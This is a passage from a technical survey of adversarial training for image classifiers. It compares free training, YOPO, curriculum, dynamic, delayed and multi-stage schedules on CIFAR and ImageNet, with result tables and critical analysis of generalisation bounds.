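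In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy on held-out images was 59.2% under PGD-10, while accuracy on test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the held-out images, but it had not trained on them. The drop may not be a failure to generalise, because the comparison changes the attack as well as the images. A network that resists ten PGD steps but not 50 would give the same result without any memorisation.

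LIET and averaged PGD training have nearly equal robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their robust generalisation gaps could still differ. Running AutoAttack on 10,000 training images for each network in the benchmark would show whether they do.

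## Free adversarial training and other ways to reuse gradients

Free adversarial training is a fast method with published robust accuracies for both training and test images, and some researchers credit it with a smaller robust generalisation gap. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues designed it to avoid the separate passes that PGD uses to build each attack (*Adversarial Training for Free!*, 2019). A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers to find the gradient for every weight. Continuing it to the pixels takes little extra computation and gives the gradient that an attack needs.

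### The algorithm

The method has one main setting, the replay count m:

1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images. At the start of training, δ is zero.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. Update the weights. Move every value of δ by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch until it has had m updates.
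5. Move to the next batch and keep δ as its starting point.

Free adversarial training divides the number of epochs by m, the number of passes over each minibatch, so it makes as many weight updates as ordinary training. With m = 8, a 200-epoch recipe becomes 25 epochs of eight passes each, or 200 passes per image. PGD-7 training needs 1,600 passes for the same number of updates. Shafahi and colleagues found that training a WideResNet took 785 minutes with the free method, 5,418 with PGD-7 and 780 with ordinary training. The free method adds little computation only relative to a long ordinary run, since the 15-epoch FGSM recipe of Wong and colleagues takes 30 passes per image.

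The shared pass makes the attacks weaker because each change to δ uses a slightly outdated gradient, computed before the latest weight update. The first update on a new batch also uses a δ computed for the previous batch's images, which affects one update in eight when m = 8 and one in two when m = 2.

Replaying batches may make the network forget other images while it trains repeatedly on one batch. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replaying batches in training without adversarial examples. Clean accuracy fell as m, the number of consecutive passes over each batch, grew, but even at m = 16 it was above the 87.3% of a network trained with PGD-7.

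The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training had robust accuracy one point higher than PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 and three points higher on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 31.8% with m = 4, compared with 36.3% for PGD-2 training, which took about three and a half times as long. The CIFAR-10 lead depends on the test attack, since free training was behind PGD-7 in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results.

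### YOPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, shorten the attack's passes instead of sharing them. Their method, YOPO, relies on the fact that the attacker's change enters the network only through the first layer, f₀. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is a product:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell = p\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta)$$

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p requires a full pass through the network, but the other factor involves only one layer. YOPO-m-n computes p with a full pass, holds it fixed for n attack steps, and repeats this m times per batch. It adds up the weight gradients from the m rounds and updates the weights once. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 attack steps with five full passes, while PGD-10 training needs 11 full passes.

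If the first layer is a plain convolution, its gradient does not depend on δ, so all n inner steps go in the same direction. Three steps of 2/255 then have the same effect as one step of 6/255.

Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
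| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10, but making fewer full passes per batch accounts for a factor of only 2.2. The rest probably comes mostly from running fewer epochs. YOPO's small lead in robustness over free training disappeared when Shafahi and colleagues ran free training with YOPO's architecture and batch size and m = 10, which gave 48.0% robust accuracy.

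Free training is nearly the same as YOPO-m-1, except that it updates the weights after every pass. Zhang and colleagues warn that this lets momentum build up within a single batch and can cause serious overfitting. They do not report the robust generalisation gap.

### Other ways to reuse gradients

*InfoCL* (2023), a text-classification method, also sums weight gradients over the K attack steps before a single update, which it likens to training on a batch K times as large. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead reuses gradient information from one epoch to the next, which avoids replaying batches.

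Reusing gradients can cause problems with batch normalisation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on both clean and attacked images, reports that the loss became undefined when the attack used stored averages and the weight update used statistics from the current batch. Using the current batch's statistics for both let information leak between images, which could help the network classify them without learning useful features.

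Teymourian and colleagues also compare SORA's two pixel gradients for early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run, the gradients' directions began to grow less similar about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

### Why simultaneous updates might generalise better

The argument that free training should also narrow the gap goes back to *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020), which compares two ways to solve a minimax problem. Gradient descent ascent (GDA) takes one minimisation step and one maximisation step at the same time, much as free training does. GDmax solves the maximisation fully before each minimisation step, and PGD training approximates this.

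Like Xiao and colleagues, they bound the gap through uniform stability. Suppose the loss's gradient changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, and the loss is strongly concave in the attack, curving downwards at a rate of at least μ. If replacing one training example moves the weights a small distance, the best attack can move up to κ = ℓ/μ times as far, because the maximum shifts easily when the loss is nearly flat around it. GDmax switches to the new best attack, which pushes the weights from the original and altered training sets further apart. Taking a single ascent step limits this feedback.

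With step sizes of c/t for the weights and cr²/t for the attack at step t, both bounds grow with the number of steps T and shrink with the number of examples n:

$$\text{gap bound}\;\propto\;\frac{T^{\,a/(a+1)}}{n},\qquad a_{\text{GDA}}=(r+1)c\ell,\quad a_{\text{GDmax}}=\Big(\frac{\kappa}{2}+1\Big)c\ell$$

GDA has the better bound for large T if r is below κ/2, so the attack's steps must not be too large relative to those of the weights. For example, if κ is 10, every other constant is 1 and the loss is between 0 and 1, the full bounds after 78,000 steps on 50,000 examples are 0.16 for GDA and 0.40 for GDmax.

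The assumptions fit adversarial training poorly. A strongly concave loss has only one maximum, whereas Mądry and colleagues' PGD restarts ended at many different points. Both step sizes must also shrink as 1/t. Farnia and Ozdaglar can still bound the gap without strong concavity for GDA but not for GDmax, though the lack of a bound does not show that the gap is large. Even in theory, simultaneous updates are not always better, because GDA's gap can grow exponentially with T when the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the attack.

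Their neural network experiments used generative adversarial networks, rather than adversarial training. In a generative adversarial network, two networks train against each other. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of faces, taking 100 maximisation steps per minimisation step produced a considerable gap after 30,000 iterations, while taking one did not. The runs with 100 steps also used a maximisation learning rate five times as high, so the number of steps was not the only difference.

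### A bound for free training

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, extended the analysis to adversarial training without assuming concavity. Their version of the algorithm starts each batch from a new random δ instead of keeping the old one. For ℓ2 attacks, a loss between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of at most c/(mt) on the t-th batch, they prove that

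$$\text{gap}\le\frac{b}{n}\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big)\Big(\frac{2LL_w\lambda}{b\beta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{\lambda+1}}\Big(\frac Tm\Big)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}},\qquad \lambda=\beta c\Big(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+\alpha\varepsilon\psi\beta\Big)^{m-1}$$

Here b is the batch size, T is the total number of weight updates and α is the attack's step size as a multiple of ε. L, L_w and β limit how fast the loss and its gradients change. The proof also assumes that the gradient with respect to the image is never shorter than 1/ψ.

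If T grows in proportion to n, this bound shrinks towards zero, while the corresponding bound for PGD training does not. Cheng and colleagues conclude that free training can generalise better. But they measured minimum gradient lengths of about 0.001, which makes ψ about 1,000. With m = 4, full-size attack steps, an ε of 128/255 and every other unknown constant set to 1, λ is about 10⁸. For 200 epochs' worth of updates on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, the bound is about 50 for free training and 28 for PGD training. Neither bound is informative, because the loss cannot exceed 1, and free training has the larger bound, contrary to their claim.

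The theory also gives FGSM training a bound comparable to that of free training, but the two methods had very different generalisation gaps in the experiments.

### Training and test accuracy

Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255. They used 200 epochs for PGD and FGSM training and 200/m epochs for free training, and attacked both the training and test images with PGD.

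| Dataset | Training | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 96.0% | 20.3% | 75.7 points |
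| CIFAR-100 | Free, m = 8 | 36.7% | 24.9% | 11.8 points |

On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD-10 to free training with m = 8 cut the robust generalisation gap by 44 points. Robust test accuracy rose by 4.5 points, and robust training accuracy fell by 39.5. Free training with m = 2 had a much smaller gap than with m = 4, but its test accuracy was 18 points lower. Under ℓ2 attacks, free training with m = 8 cut the gap from 34.4 points to 8.9, while test accuracy stayed almost the same (65.6% for PGD-10 and 65.4% for free training).

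Applying the same idea to TRADES gave a similar result. Over five runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap fell from 35.3 points to 11.4, but average robust test accuracy also fell, from 50.4% to 49.8%. In the ℓ2 experiments, test accuracy rose by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on CIFAR-100.

The main comparison used PGD networks from the end of training, after robust overfitting had begun. An appendix gives figures for runs stopped at epoch 50, before the first learning-rate cut. At that point, PGD training had 53.7% robust accuracy on the training images and 47.1% on the test images, a gap of 6.6 points. The finished m = 8 run had similar figures, so stopping PGD training early removes most of free training's advantage. At the equivalent point, free training had a smaller gap of 1.6 points but also a lower robust test accuracy of 35.4%.

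Epoch 50 was probably not the best place to stop PGD-10 training. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped PreAct ResNet-18 reached 53.1% accuracy under PGD-10, about five points above the best free network here, although it used a larger weight decay. Free training does save computation, since the m = 8 run took 200 passes per image and PGD-10 stopped at epoch 50 took 550. A fairer test of simultaneous updates would give PGD training a short schedule with its own learning-rate cuts and compare the two methods at equal robust training accuracy.

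Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 10,000 to 50,000 while keeping the number of updates fixed. The gap shrank faster with more data under free training, as their theory predicts. This could also happen because free training fits the larger sets less closely.

They did not test with AutoAttack, but free training kept its lead over PGD training under Square Attack and attacks built on other networks. They take this as evidence against gradient masking. But Square Attack is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and free training's lead in the original CIFAR-10 results disappeared under the full set.

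### Free training in current comparisons

Researchers still use free training when they need robust networks quickly. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, uses it for all its adversarially trained models. But newer fast methods produce more robust networks. In the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao measured free training's accuracy under AutoAttack at 44.3% on CIFAR-10, 21.8% on CIFAR-100 and 13.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Training took 33 minutes on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM took about as long to train, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was three to five points higher on each dataset.

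Free training ranked 16th of 21 methods on CIFAR-10, 14th of 21 on CIFAR-100 and 16th of 20 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it was as robust as PGD training without weight averaging, but its clean accuracy was lower (75.2% against 85.4%). PGD training with weight averaging, which is the fairer comparison, was 6.2 points more robust than free training. Free training was consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three CIFAR-10 runs, compared with 5.3 for FGSM with a random start.

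## Schedules that start with clean or weakly attacked images

Staged schedules reduce computation by changing the attack during training, whereas free adversarial training reduces the computation per attack step. An epoch of PGD-10 training takes 11 passes per image and an epoch on clean images takes one, so a run that spends half its epochs on clean images averages six. This could make the network less robust, but several researchers argue that strong attacks early in training help little or even do harm.

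### Curriculum adversarial training

Curriculum learning means training on easy examples first and harder ones later. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to attacks. They had trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 and seen robust test accuracy peak at around 45% and then fall, while robust training accuracy kept rising. This was two years before Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. Cai and colleagues blamed the use of a strong attack from the first epoch, and proposed building up to it in lessons:

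1. Train on clean images, which counts as an attack with zero steps.
2. After each epoch, measure the share of validation images that withstand every attack up to the current number of steps.
3. When this share has not improved for ten epochs, return to the best weights so far and add one step to the attack.
4. Finish after the lesson with K steps, where K is 7 on CIFAR-10.

The schedule saves less computation than it seems to, because the method discards the last ten epochs of each of its eight lessons. Those epochs take 360 passes per image in total, the same as 45 epochs of PGD-7 training. The validation attacks after every epoch add further computation.

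The networks also lost robustness to weaker attacks as training moved to stronger ones. On SVHN, accuracy under a six-step attack was nearly 100% after training on seven-step attacks but below 10% after training on nine-step attacks. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed examples from all the attack strengths used so far into each batch. They also rounded every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying a test image.

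The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The full set of attacks includes PGD with up to 100 steps, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attacks generated using other networks.

| Training | PGD with up to 7 steps | Full set of attacks | Full set, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 throughout | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Curriculum | 67.5% | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum with mixed batches | 73.4% | 2.9% | 65.9% |

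Without rounding, the curriculum produced a network about four points less robust than ordinary PGD training did. When mixed batches were also used, the network resisted the attacks used in training but almost no stronger ones. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, although the training attack took several steps rather than one. The attack's design may have contributed. It always started from the clean image and took K steps of exactly ε/K, so training covered a narrow set of perturbations. Ordinary PGD-10 training with this attack had the same problem on SVHN, where one network's accuracy was 88% under PGD-10 and 9% under PGD-50.

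The published gain of about 20 points therefore depends on rounding. The 16 levels are about 16/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 can still push nearly every pixel value to a neighbouring level. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so some of the gain may be gradient masking. Earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite broke rounding when it was the only defence.

### Measuring how far an attack has converged

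Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, objected to using the number of steps as a measure of strength, since extra steps can overshoot. They measured instead how much further the attack could still raise the loss. If δ is the current change to the image and g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image, their criterion is

$$c=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle \delta'-\delta,\,g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle$$

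This is the largest further increase in loss within the radius if the loss were linear from that point on. For example, two pixel values might have gradients of 3 and −1, with a radius of 8/255. If the attack has raised the first by 8/255 and left the second alone, only changing the second can still increase the loss. Lowering it by 8/255 would add 8/255 to the loss, so c is about 0.031. c is zero when every pixel value with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge of its allowed range that maximises the loss, or when the gradient has vanished.

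Wang, Ma and colleagues tracked c while training an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs. c was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, and they took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early in training. To test this, they replaced PGD-10 with FGSM for the first 20 epochs only. The final network was more robust, and the PGD attacks late in training converged better.

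The experiment is better evidence than the criterion c, because c is proportional to the size of the gradient. A network with small gradients therefore gets a low c even if the attack is no better. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that gradients are small at the start of adversarial training when the radius is large, and this could produce the same pattern without any overfitting.

Their method, dynamic training, stops the attack on each image once c falls below a threshold that shrinks during the run:

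$$c_t=\max\Big(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\Big)$$

With c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100. The schedule probably saves little computation, because the attack on a batch continues until every image has reached the threshold or used all its steps.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column shows accuracy against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The first WideResNet row repeats the figures that Mądry and colleagues published.

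| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | PGD-10 throughout | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8-layer | Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| 8-layer | Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| WideResNet | PGD-7 throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The curriculum hardly changed robust accuracy under PGD-20 and lowered it under Carlini and Wagner's attack, by 4.5 points on the WideResNet. Dynamic training did better, but its lead on the WideResNet shrank from 2.9 points under PGD-20 to 0.5 points under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 0.5 points is about one standard error on 10,000 test images. The clearest benefit of an easy start was the 6-point rise in clean accuracy on the small network.

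Wang, Ma and colleagues also proved that dynamic training approaches a point where the gradient of the training loss is small. The remaining error in that guarantee grows with the value of c that the attacks reach, so looser attacks can only weaken the guarantee. The theorem shows that the method can work but doesn't explain why an easy start would help.

Friendly adversarial training also strengthens its attacks as training proceeds, but without a preset timetable, because it stops each attack soon after it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of attack steps rose as the network became harder to fool, with small jumps when they cut the learning rate at epochs 60 and 90. They report that the method beats both the curriculum and dynamic training on a WideResNet. At a training radius of 8/255, though, it scored 46.1% under PGD-20, below dynamic training's 48.7%. It overtook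 dynamic training, with 49.9%, only when they doubled the training radius.

### How weak attacks can help early and hurt late

In the stability theory, weaker training attacks lead to a larger bound on the robust generalisation gap, but this result is for runs that use attacks of the same quality throughout. These results do not necessarily contradict it, because a network trained with, for example, FGSM for 20 epochs and then PGD for 100 has had plenty of time to learn from strong attacks.

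The forgetting that Cai and colleagues observed suggests why the order matters. If two further lessons can erase a network's resistance to a six-step attack, later training can also erase the effects of a weak start. Weak attacks in the last stage should do lasting damage because no training follows to repair it. Wang, Ma and colleagues likewise found that it was the quality of the attacks late in training that correlated with final robustness.

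The proof by Xiao and colleagues can be extended to a run that starts on clean images. In their bound, the attack adds a term η, multiplied by the learning rate, at every step. A step on clean images has no such term, so under the same assumptions

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\; L\Big(\frac{2L}{n}\sum_{\text{all steps}}\alpha_t+\eta\sum_{\text{attacked steps}}\alpha_t\Big)$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 5. Training on clean images until epoch 85 then removes about 80% of the second sum, which is by far the larger part of the bound.

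The bound supports starting on clean images, but not starting with FGSM. It counts a weak attack in the first epoch as much as one in the last, or more if the learning rate is higher in the first epoch. It is also far too loose to predict the size of any real gap. The argument for weak early attacks therefore depends on experiments.

### Delayed adversarial training

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, replaced the attacked images in early training with clean ones. They first trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with standard PGD-10 adversarial training, saving its weights during the run. They then used each saved network to attack the test images and tested the final network on the attacked images. The final network classified images attacked using the early networks almost as well as clean images. The attacks became much more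 effective only around the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the early attacks are largely wasted. Their test is weak evidence for this because it measures how well attacks transfer between two networks. An attack from epoch 10 targets the network's weaknesses at that epoch, and correcting those could still help. Even attacks from a separately trained robust network transferred poorly in their experiments, leaving accuracy at 69.4%, compared with 49.7% under direct attack. That result does not show that the attacks used to train the other network were useless.

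Training runs with different switching points are more convincing. Robust accuracy was close to zero during the clean phase and rose very quickly after the switch to adversarial training. Most switching points gave a network at least as robust as one from ordinary PGD training. Switching after the learning-rate cut lowered both clean and robust accuracy, so in these runs a network fully trained on clean images was a poor starting point.

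The method, delayed adversarial training, chooses the switch automatically:

1. Train on clean images and record the average training loss of each epoch.
2. Compare it with the mean over the previous W epochs.
3. Once the two differ by less than D per cent, switch to PGD-10 for the rest of the run.

W and D need tuning. The full runs lasted 155 epochs. The early-stopped runs ended after the first learning-rate cut, once the loss on clean test images was within 5% of its average over the previous five epochs. The table gives training time and robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255.

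| Dataset and network | Length | PGD-10 throughout | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Full | 48.5% (14.7 h) | 49.7% (7.8 h) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Early stop | 49.2% (10.9 h) | 53.6% (4.1 h) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Full | 41.0% (6.8 h) | 41.1% (3.7 h) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Early stop | 42.3% (5.0 h) | 41.6% (1.8 h) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Full | 37.0% (2.5 h) | 40.4% (1.6 h) |
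| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Early stop | 40.6% (1.9 h) | 41.1% (0.9 h) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Full | 15.2% (6.9 h) | 15.2% (4.0 h) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Full | 14.2% (2.6 h) | 14.2% (1.4 h) |

Delaying the attacks consistently saves a lot of time. Judging from the timings, the WideResNet switched to adversarial training at about epoch 86, and the early-stopped run ended near epoch 116, after only 30 epochs of it. That is roughly 420 passes per image. A PGD-10 run that cuts its learning rate at epoch 60 and stops five epochs later takes 715, and Rice and colleagues lost little robustness by stopping then. The delay therefore saves about 40% even compared with an ordinary schedule that is already short. Gupta and colleagues also tested the delay on a shortened schedule, where it reduced training time from 9.5 hours to 6.8 and raised robust accuracy by almost two points.

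The gain in robustness is less certain. With early stopping, the delayed WideResNet was 4.4 points ahead, but the ResNet-18 was only 0.5 points ahead and the ResNet-50 was 0.7 points behind. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy did not change, though clean accuracy rose by two points or more.

The stopping rule may also have favoured the delayed WideResNet. It depends on the loss on clean images, which does not reveal robust overfitting, and it stopped the ordinary run at about epoch 115. In the run by Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked soon after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, so Gupta and colleagues' ordinary network may already have declined by the time it stopped. Comparing the best checkpoints from the ordinary and delayed runs on held-out attacked images would settle this.

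Delaying the attacks did not reliably prevent robust overfitting either. On the ResNet-18, the delayed network lost 0.7 points between the early stop and the end of training, while the ordinary one lost 3.6. On the WideResNet, the delayed network lost 3.9 points and the ordinary one lost 0.7.

Gupta and colleagues claim that their method improves generalisation because the WideResNet trained with it had a higher training loss than the ordinarily trained network but also a higher robust test accuracy. This suggests a smaller gap. But the delayed network had trained on attacked images for far fewer epochs, so it had less time to memorise them, much as if training had stopped earlier. Gupta and colleagues did not report robust accuracy on the training images.

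All the direct attacks in their tests were versions of PGD. The early-stopped WideResNet led by 3.8 points under 100 PGD steps, so its robustness was not limited to short attacks. An attack with a different loss function could still change the comparison, as it did for dynamic training. They also used a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, which Pang and colleagues found lowers robust accuracy by several points on a similar network, so the lead might disappear with better settings.

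### Multi-stage training

Wang, Song and colleagues, whose formula for counting passes appeared earlier, designed a schedule that returns to clean images throughout the run. Their starting point was an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which FGSM training collapsed at epoch 19 but PGD-2 training did not collapse in 60 epochs. They reasoned that occasional multi-step attacks might be enough to keep single-step training stable. Wang, Song and colleagues call the method MOAT, for multi-stage optimization based adversarial training, and it repeats a cycle of three epochs:

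1. One epoch on mixup images, blended from clean ones. This takes one pass per image.
2. One epoch on single-step attacks with a random start and a step of 1.25ε, as in the recipe by Wong and colleagues. This takes two passes.
3. One epoch on PGD-K attacks, which takes K+1 passes.

The average is (K+4)/3 passes per image per epoch. With K = 2 that is two passes, the same as FGSM training, and with K = 5 it is three, the same as PGD-2. An improved version, IMOAT, raises K during training, for example from two steps in the first third to five in the second and eight in the last, which also averages three passes.

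Wang, Song and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two learning-rate schedules, a cyclic one over 60 epochs and a piecewise one over 200. The table gives training time and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Passes per epoch | 60 epochs, cyclic | 200 epochs, piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 0.0% (123 min) | 0.0% (402 min) |
| IMOAT, K = 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 42.4% (123 min) | 32.7% (413 min) |
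| PGD-2 | 3 | 41.9% (179 min) | 33.6% (596 min) |
| MOAT, K = 5 | 3 | 43.7% (182 min) | 35.5% (603 min) |
| IMOAT, K = 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 45.7% (183 min) | 36.2% (619 min) |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 46.9% (464 min) | 37.9% (1,565 min) |

In the 60-epoch runs, IMOAT came within 1.2 points of PGD-7's robust accuracy and took about 40% as long to train. It was also 3.8 points more robust than PGD-2, which took equally long. On CIFAR-100, IMOAT nearly matched PGD-7, with 23.3% against 23.4%.

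On CIFAR-10, the choice of schedule had a much larger effect on robustness than staging, which mainly saved time. Moving from 200 epochs to 60 raised robust accuracy by 9.0 points for PGD-7 and 9.5 for IMOAT. The 60-epoch PGD-7 run took less time than the 200-epoch IMOAT run, and its robust accuracy was almost 11 points higher.

The learning-rate schedule changed along with the length of the run, so length may not fully explain the difference. The 200-epoch runs cut the rate at epoch 60 and trained at lower rates for the remaining 140 epochs, which is when robust overfitting usually develops. The cyclic runs ended as their rate reached zero. The figures appear to be for the final networks, since the collapsed FGSM runs score zero. Choosing the best checkpoint of each 200-epoch run would probably remove much of the difference.

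Part of MOAT's lead over PGD-2 may come from mixup-style augmentation, which the PGD-2 baseline did not include. When Wang, Song and colleagues used unaltered clean images in the first stage of the cycle, the network was less robust than with mixup or a related way of combining images.

The comparison also lacks an ordinary PGD-7 run with the same computation. IMOAT's 60 epochs take 180 passes per image, enough for about 22 epochs of PGD-7. Wong and colleagues' longer PGD-7 run, which lasted about 40 epochs judging by its timing, reached 50.7% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. With the same architecture and the same kind of test, the 60-epoch PGD-7 run here reached 49.0%, no better than IMOAT. Staging's advantage over a well-tuned short PGD-7 run might therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

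The most useful evidence on the order of attacks comes from varying the number of attack steps, K, within the method. IMOAT with two, then five, then eight steps was more robust than MOAT with eight steps throughout, even though it needed three passes per epoch instead of four. Both runs used eight steps in the last third of training, so the weaker attacks earlier did not reduce robustness and may have improved it.

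Wang, Song and colleagues say that their method narrows the performance gap, meaning how far single-step training falls short of multi-step training. Their main results do not include robust accuracy on training images, so they do not show whether the robust generalisation gap changed. A network that spends a third of its epochs on clean images probably fits its attacked training images less closely than one trained with PGD-7 throughout. With nearly equal test accuracy, its robust generalisation gap would then be smaller only because of the poorer fit.

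### Later staged methods

Two related methods from 2025 switch once from clean to attacked images. *TAET*, the study of unbalanced training sets, starts with ordinary training to stabilise the network and limit robust overfitting. When it switches to attacked images, it also adds loss terms that favour the classes with the highest loss, so its results do not isolate the effect of the clean phase.

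In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that phase separately. They trained one network on clean images for 20 epochs and then with PGD-20 for 80, and another with PGD-20 for all 100. On a ResNet-50, an epoch took 19 seconds with clean images and 124 with attacks, so the clean phase cut total training time by 17%. Robustness rose sharply within a few epochs of the switch to PGD-20, as it had for Gupta and colleagues. A vision transformer took longer to adapt, about ten epochs.

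The final networks were about equally robust. In one set of runs, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 36.3% with attacks throughout and 36.7% with the clean start. In another set, it was 36.2% for both schedules. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly lower with the clean start, at 16.2% compared with 16.6%. The clean start raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two or three points.

These baselines are weak. In the FastAT Benchmark, PGD training without weight averaging reached 44.3% on CIFAR-10. *Ignition Phase* reports 19.6% for TRADES, compared with 53.1% for the original network. Starting with clean images raised the TRADES figure to 21.9%, but a gain over such a poorly trained network may not carry over to a well-trained one.

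The study also varied the length of the clean phase in a 100-epoch run:

| Clean epochs | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 40.1% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 35.1% |

In the *Ignition Phase* runs, robustness declined once more than 30% of the epochs were clean. Gupta and colleagues could use clean images for more than half of their run without losing robustness. One possible reason is the learning rate, which they held at its initial value until after the switch to attacked images. In the *Ignition Phase* runs, it followed a cosine curve and had already halved by epoch 50, which may have left the network less able to adapt to attacks. If so, the number of epochs with attacked images at a high learning rate matters more than the share of clean epochs.

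Wang, Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They bound the final network's loss on attacked images by its average loss over all stages of training, plus a term for how much the training data changed between stages. They suggest that a clean start makes that change smaller inside the network. But the first step of the argument assumes that the final loss is no higher than the average over the stages, which is usually false with a clean start because the early losses, measured on clean images, are low.

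They also reran curriculum adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It had the highest clean accuracy of the three methods, at 73.0%, but the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 34.6%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary PGD training and 36.6% for the clean start. In the original ablation, the curriculum alone also lowered robustness.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes SPGAT, a 2024 method by Lin and Liao that builds each epoch's attacks on those from previous epochs instead of starting again from the original images. The attacks grow stronger as training proceeds.

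*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) mixes clean and attacked images within each batch instead of using them in separate stages. The method runs PGD only on the images it ranks as most influential, then adds the loss on those attacked images to the loss on the whole clean batch. If it selects a share ρ of the images, the attack takes ρK passes per image on average and the two losses take another 1 + ρ. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the total is 4.3 passes instead of 11. A staged PGD-10 schedule would need clean images for two thirds of its epochs to save as much. Gupta and colleagues' early-stopped WideResNet used clean images for about three quarters of its run, but in the *Ignition Phase* runs robustness was already lower when 40% of the epochs were clean.

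## Adversarial fine-tuning of a pretrained model

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a pretrained network, often one published by someone else, and trains it briefly on adversarially perturbed images. If the network has already learned useful features, a few epochs of this training might be enough, and a short run leaves little time for robust overfitting.

### Ten epochs after ordinary training

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, proposed a two-step plan:

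1. Train on clean images in the usual way. On CIFAR-10 they trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value three times.
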